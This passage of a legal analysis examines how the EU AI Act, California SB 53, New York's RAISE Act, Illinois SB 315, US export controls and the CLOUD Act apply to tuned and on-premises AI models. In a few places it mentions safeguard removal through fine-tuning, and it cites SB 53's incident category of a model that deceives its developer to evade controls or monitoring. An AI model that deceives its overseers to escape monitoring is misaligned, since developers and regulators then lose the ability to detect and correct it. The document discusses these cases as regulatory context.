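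The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. The Commission expects few companies to meet the one-third test now, and more to meet it as tuning uses more computing power. It may also change its approach.

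A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its changes and new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, though, the Commission presumes the new version has it too. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the safety and security duties for that version.

### Who answers for smaller changes

Almost every customer that tunes a model will stay below the threshold. Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must then ensure that the tuned version complies. By implication, the original provider must, even if it had no part in the tuning.

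This is reasonable when the provider does the training. When OpenAI tunes GPT-4.1 on an insurer's letters, it runs the job, keeps the weights and tests the result. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may help decide who modified a model through an API. If so, OpenAI is probably the modifier, and the Commission treats a model as the same one when its own provider develops it further.

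It is much harder on a developer that has licensed readable weights. The software firm can train the hospital's copy without telling the developer, and the Act gives the developer no right to be told. Orrick recommends that developers write that right into their contracts, along with the right to audit customers, limits on what customers may change, and compensation if a customer's breach leads to a fine. A developer of open-weight models can't easily use such terms, because it loses the Act's exemptions for open-source models if it places any limits on modification other than proportionate safety limits.

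Branding might also shift responsibility. EU guidance on product rules suggests that a firm selling a modified product under its own name can become responsible for it, and Orrick thinks this could apply to models. The software firm might then become a provider by selling its version as "MedNotes", however little training it had done.

### Small changes with large effects

Computing power is a poor measure of how much tuning changes a model's safety. Fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated questions. If each example had 500 tokens, the same training on the trillion-weight model would take 0.00006% of the original compute, so it would not count as a significant change under the one-third test.

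Under the European Commission's test, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is only an indicator of such a change. A regulator could therefore argue that somebody who deliberately strips the safeguards from a powerful model has changed its systemic risk and become its provider. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the rule more narrowly, as applying "specifically" when the tuning exceeds a third of the original compute. The Commission also generally ignores safeguards when it decides whether a model has systemic risk, so a defence lawyer could argue that removing them left the risk unchanged.

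The Commission's reasoning suggests a better defence of the threshold. Large modifications justify new duties partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change the risk, but the effects of small modifications are easier to predict. Researchers have known since 2023 that ordinary tuning can weaken safeguards, so a developer that sells tuning can test for this in advance and check the results. It would also make little sense to require a hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters to assess the risk of biological weapons.

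This defence works for tuning that the provider runs. When the weights are readable, it leaves the main responsibility with a company that may not know what anyone has done to the model. A rule that also covered deliberate removal of safeguards, regardless of how much compute it took, would close much of this gap without affecting ordinary customers.

### What ordinary customers still owe

A company that avoids the duties for models may still have duties for the product it builds with one. Those duties depend on the product's purpose rather than on training compute. For example, under draft guidance that Mayer Brown describes, an employer that tunes a model to rank job applicants would be operating a high-risk system if the scores were the main basis for its decisions. The same would be true if it used the model untuned.

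The July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027. These rules may require little or nothing for a model that drafts summaries or assigns claim codes. The intended use of the model therefore matters more to a customer than the one-third threshold.

### What the three state laws cover

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to "frontier developers", companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties. New York adopted California's thresholds by amendment, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The trillion-weight model in the example, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would be outside all three laws, but the EU would presume it poses systemic risk.

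| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When that time starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that one has occurred | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
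| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

California's SB 53 covers copies on a customer's premises. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other ...", which includes putting Claude in an AI Factory. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, has almost the same wording. New York's law probably has the same reach, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a template.

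SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. The framework must cover the developer's frontier models, with no exception for models that run on someone else's premises.

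The framework must also describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from theft. The law doesn't define "unreleased". The term most naturally covers closed weights in a customer's data centre, because they are unpublished, but a developer could argue that a model on general sale has been released.

A frontier developer in California must publish a report on a model's intended uses and restrictions before deploying a "substantially modified" version of it, and a large developer must add a summary of its risk assessments. If OpenAI tunes a model and supplies it to one bank, that could count as deploying a substantially modified version. But large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial, and they are unlikely to choose a test that would require a report for every customer's tuning job.

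If the bank tunes the model itself with readable weights, it becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations of its own. The tuning in the earlier example used 0.0006% of that. The Illinois wording is less precise because its definition of a frontier model counts the original training along with later changes. It would still be strange to treat a bank as the developer of GPT-5 because it adjusted the model's tone.

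Illinois's audits cover large developers, not their customers. An independent auditor must check whether the developer follows the rules on frameworks and public reports, and must have access to all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor could ask Anthropic how it applies its framework to AI Factories, but couldn't demand entry to a bank that hosts one unless the bank's contract with Anthropic allowed it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

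These penalties don't compensate anyone. IRMI notes that New York's law gives individuals no right to sue under it. A patient harmed by a hospital's tuned model would have to rely on other law, such as negligence, and the companies would probably argue over what they had promised in their contracts.

### Reporting an incident the developer cannot see

Because a developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about, all three states start the reporting period only when the developer learns enough about the incident. If a model causes an incident at an air-gapped site and nobody tells the developer, the developer has not missed a deadline.

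SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" further narrows the duty to report. Unauthorised access to the weights, or theft of them, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied Claude from a bank's server room and nobody was hurt, this law would not require Anthropic to tell California. Most other incidents it covers also involve actual harm, so a developer might well learn of them from the police or the news.

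The exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring and thereby greatly increases catastrophic risk. This counts as an incident even if nobody is injured, so it may go unnoticed without monitoring. The wording also fits self-hosting badly, because a model that deceives a bank's security team, or AWS's, has not clearly deceived "the frontier developer".

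Newer monitoring systems could make the reporting rules more demanding. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing alerts the company without showing it the text, so a severe alert might prompt OpenAI to ask the customer what happened. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period could start once the customer's answer supports a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. New York seems to leave developers more time to investigate. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes a period that starts when the developer has determined that an incident occurred. Developers there can also specify in their reports what they controlled and what somebody else controlled.

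In California and Illinois, members of the public can report incidents too, so a bank employee could go directly to the state. But neither law requires the customer to tell the developer anything. A developer that takes its own framework seriously should require this in the contract, with a deadline short enough for the developer to meet the state's. A large developer also can't legally mislead the public about how it follows its framework, so a company that advertises continuous monitoring should make clear if that excludes models running in its customers' buildings.

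SB 53 and the engrossed Illinois text also exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The Pentagon's lawful use of Claude on a classified network, which Anthropic cannot see, is therefore largely outside both measures.

The EU can question providers more directly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission reportedly also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A provider can answer fully only for deployments it can observe. Wilson Sonsini, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), considers it difficult to predict how the EU's AI Office will use its new powers.

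### Export controls on weights

When a customer abroad uses Claude through an API, the model's weights can stay in the United States. An on-premises copy may have to cross a border, which could make it subject to export controls, the licensing rules governments use to keep sensitive technology from certain countries and buyers.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework. Along with new limits on chips, the rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights and made exceptions for companies based in the United States and some allied countries. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it.

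It is unclear whether any general control on weights has replaced it. Even without one, the US government can use export law to interrupt access to a closed model within days of its release, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

A different US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including companies that use the chips remotely. The requirement depends on who uses the chips, whatever model they run. A data centre in the Gulf that rented machines to a Chinese developer could need a licence even if it ran only open-weight models. A Brazilian bank that used an AI Factory for its own staff would not be supplying computing power to anyone in China.

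### Why some models are available only in certain countries

AWS and Anthropic offer Fable in AI Factories only in selected countries, and they have cited no law that explains the list. The Commerce Department abandoned the January 2025 rule, otherwise an obvious explanation, long before Claude became available in AI Factories. The chip rule doesn't distinguish between Fable and Opus, which can run on the same machines.

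The AI Act also doesn't explain well why a developer would restrict the territory only of copies on customers' premises. A developer that supplies a model outside the EU can avoid becoming its provider in the EU by clearly excluding use there. That is a legal reason to restrict a model's territory, but it applies to models sold through an API as well.

The sellers may have agreed the list with the US government, perhaps because of the June directive, or they may trust some countries more than others to protect their most valuable weights. Cornelißen attributes the choice to the providers, which is probably right on the public evidence, though customers would see much the same thing if the government had imposed an unpublished condition.

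### The CLOUD Act and machines abroad

Running a model on-premises doesn't guarantee that a European bank can keep its data away from American authorities, though that may be part of its reason for doing so. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with the right legal order can require certain American service providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if it is stored abroad.

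AWS owns and runs the machines in an AI Factory, which suggests that it controls the data on them. But AWS also says its staff can't log in to the servers or read their memory, and a company can't easily hand over data it can't read. Neither AWS nor Anthropic explains how far the Act applies in such a case, which Cornelißen considers the most important omission from their announcements.

Both sides have good arguments. The bank could argue that AWS controls the equipment but not the prompts, much as a landlord controls a building but not the papers in a tenant's safe. The US government could reply that AWS writes and updates the software, so it could give itself access to the prompts. The CLOUD Act itself doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt data. It is harder to say whether a court could use some other power to order a change to the software. If it did, attestation might reveal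 the change to a customer who was checking.

What an order can reach also depends on what data each company keeps. Administrators manage an AI Factory through AWS's public cloud, so AWS presumably holds account names, billing records and some usage data there, and an order could reach these without anyone breaking into the machine. A bank that must keep a 30-day record of its prompts can reduce the risk by encrypting the record with keys it holds outside AWS.

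Google's connected version of Gemini raises a similar question, because Google manages the software on servers that the customer owns. Google has less practical control over the air-gapped version, especially if the customer's staff run it. If a European bank ran an open-weight model on its own servers and no American company managed them, the US authorities would have no American provider to serve with an order. They could still approach the bank if it did business in the United States.
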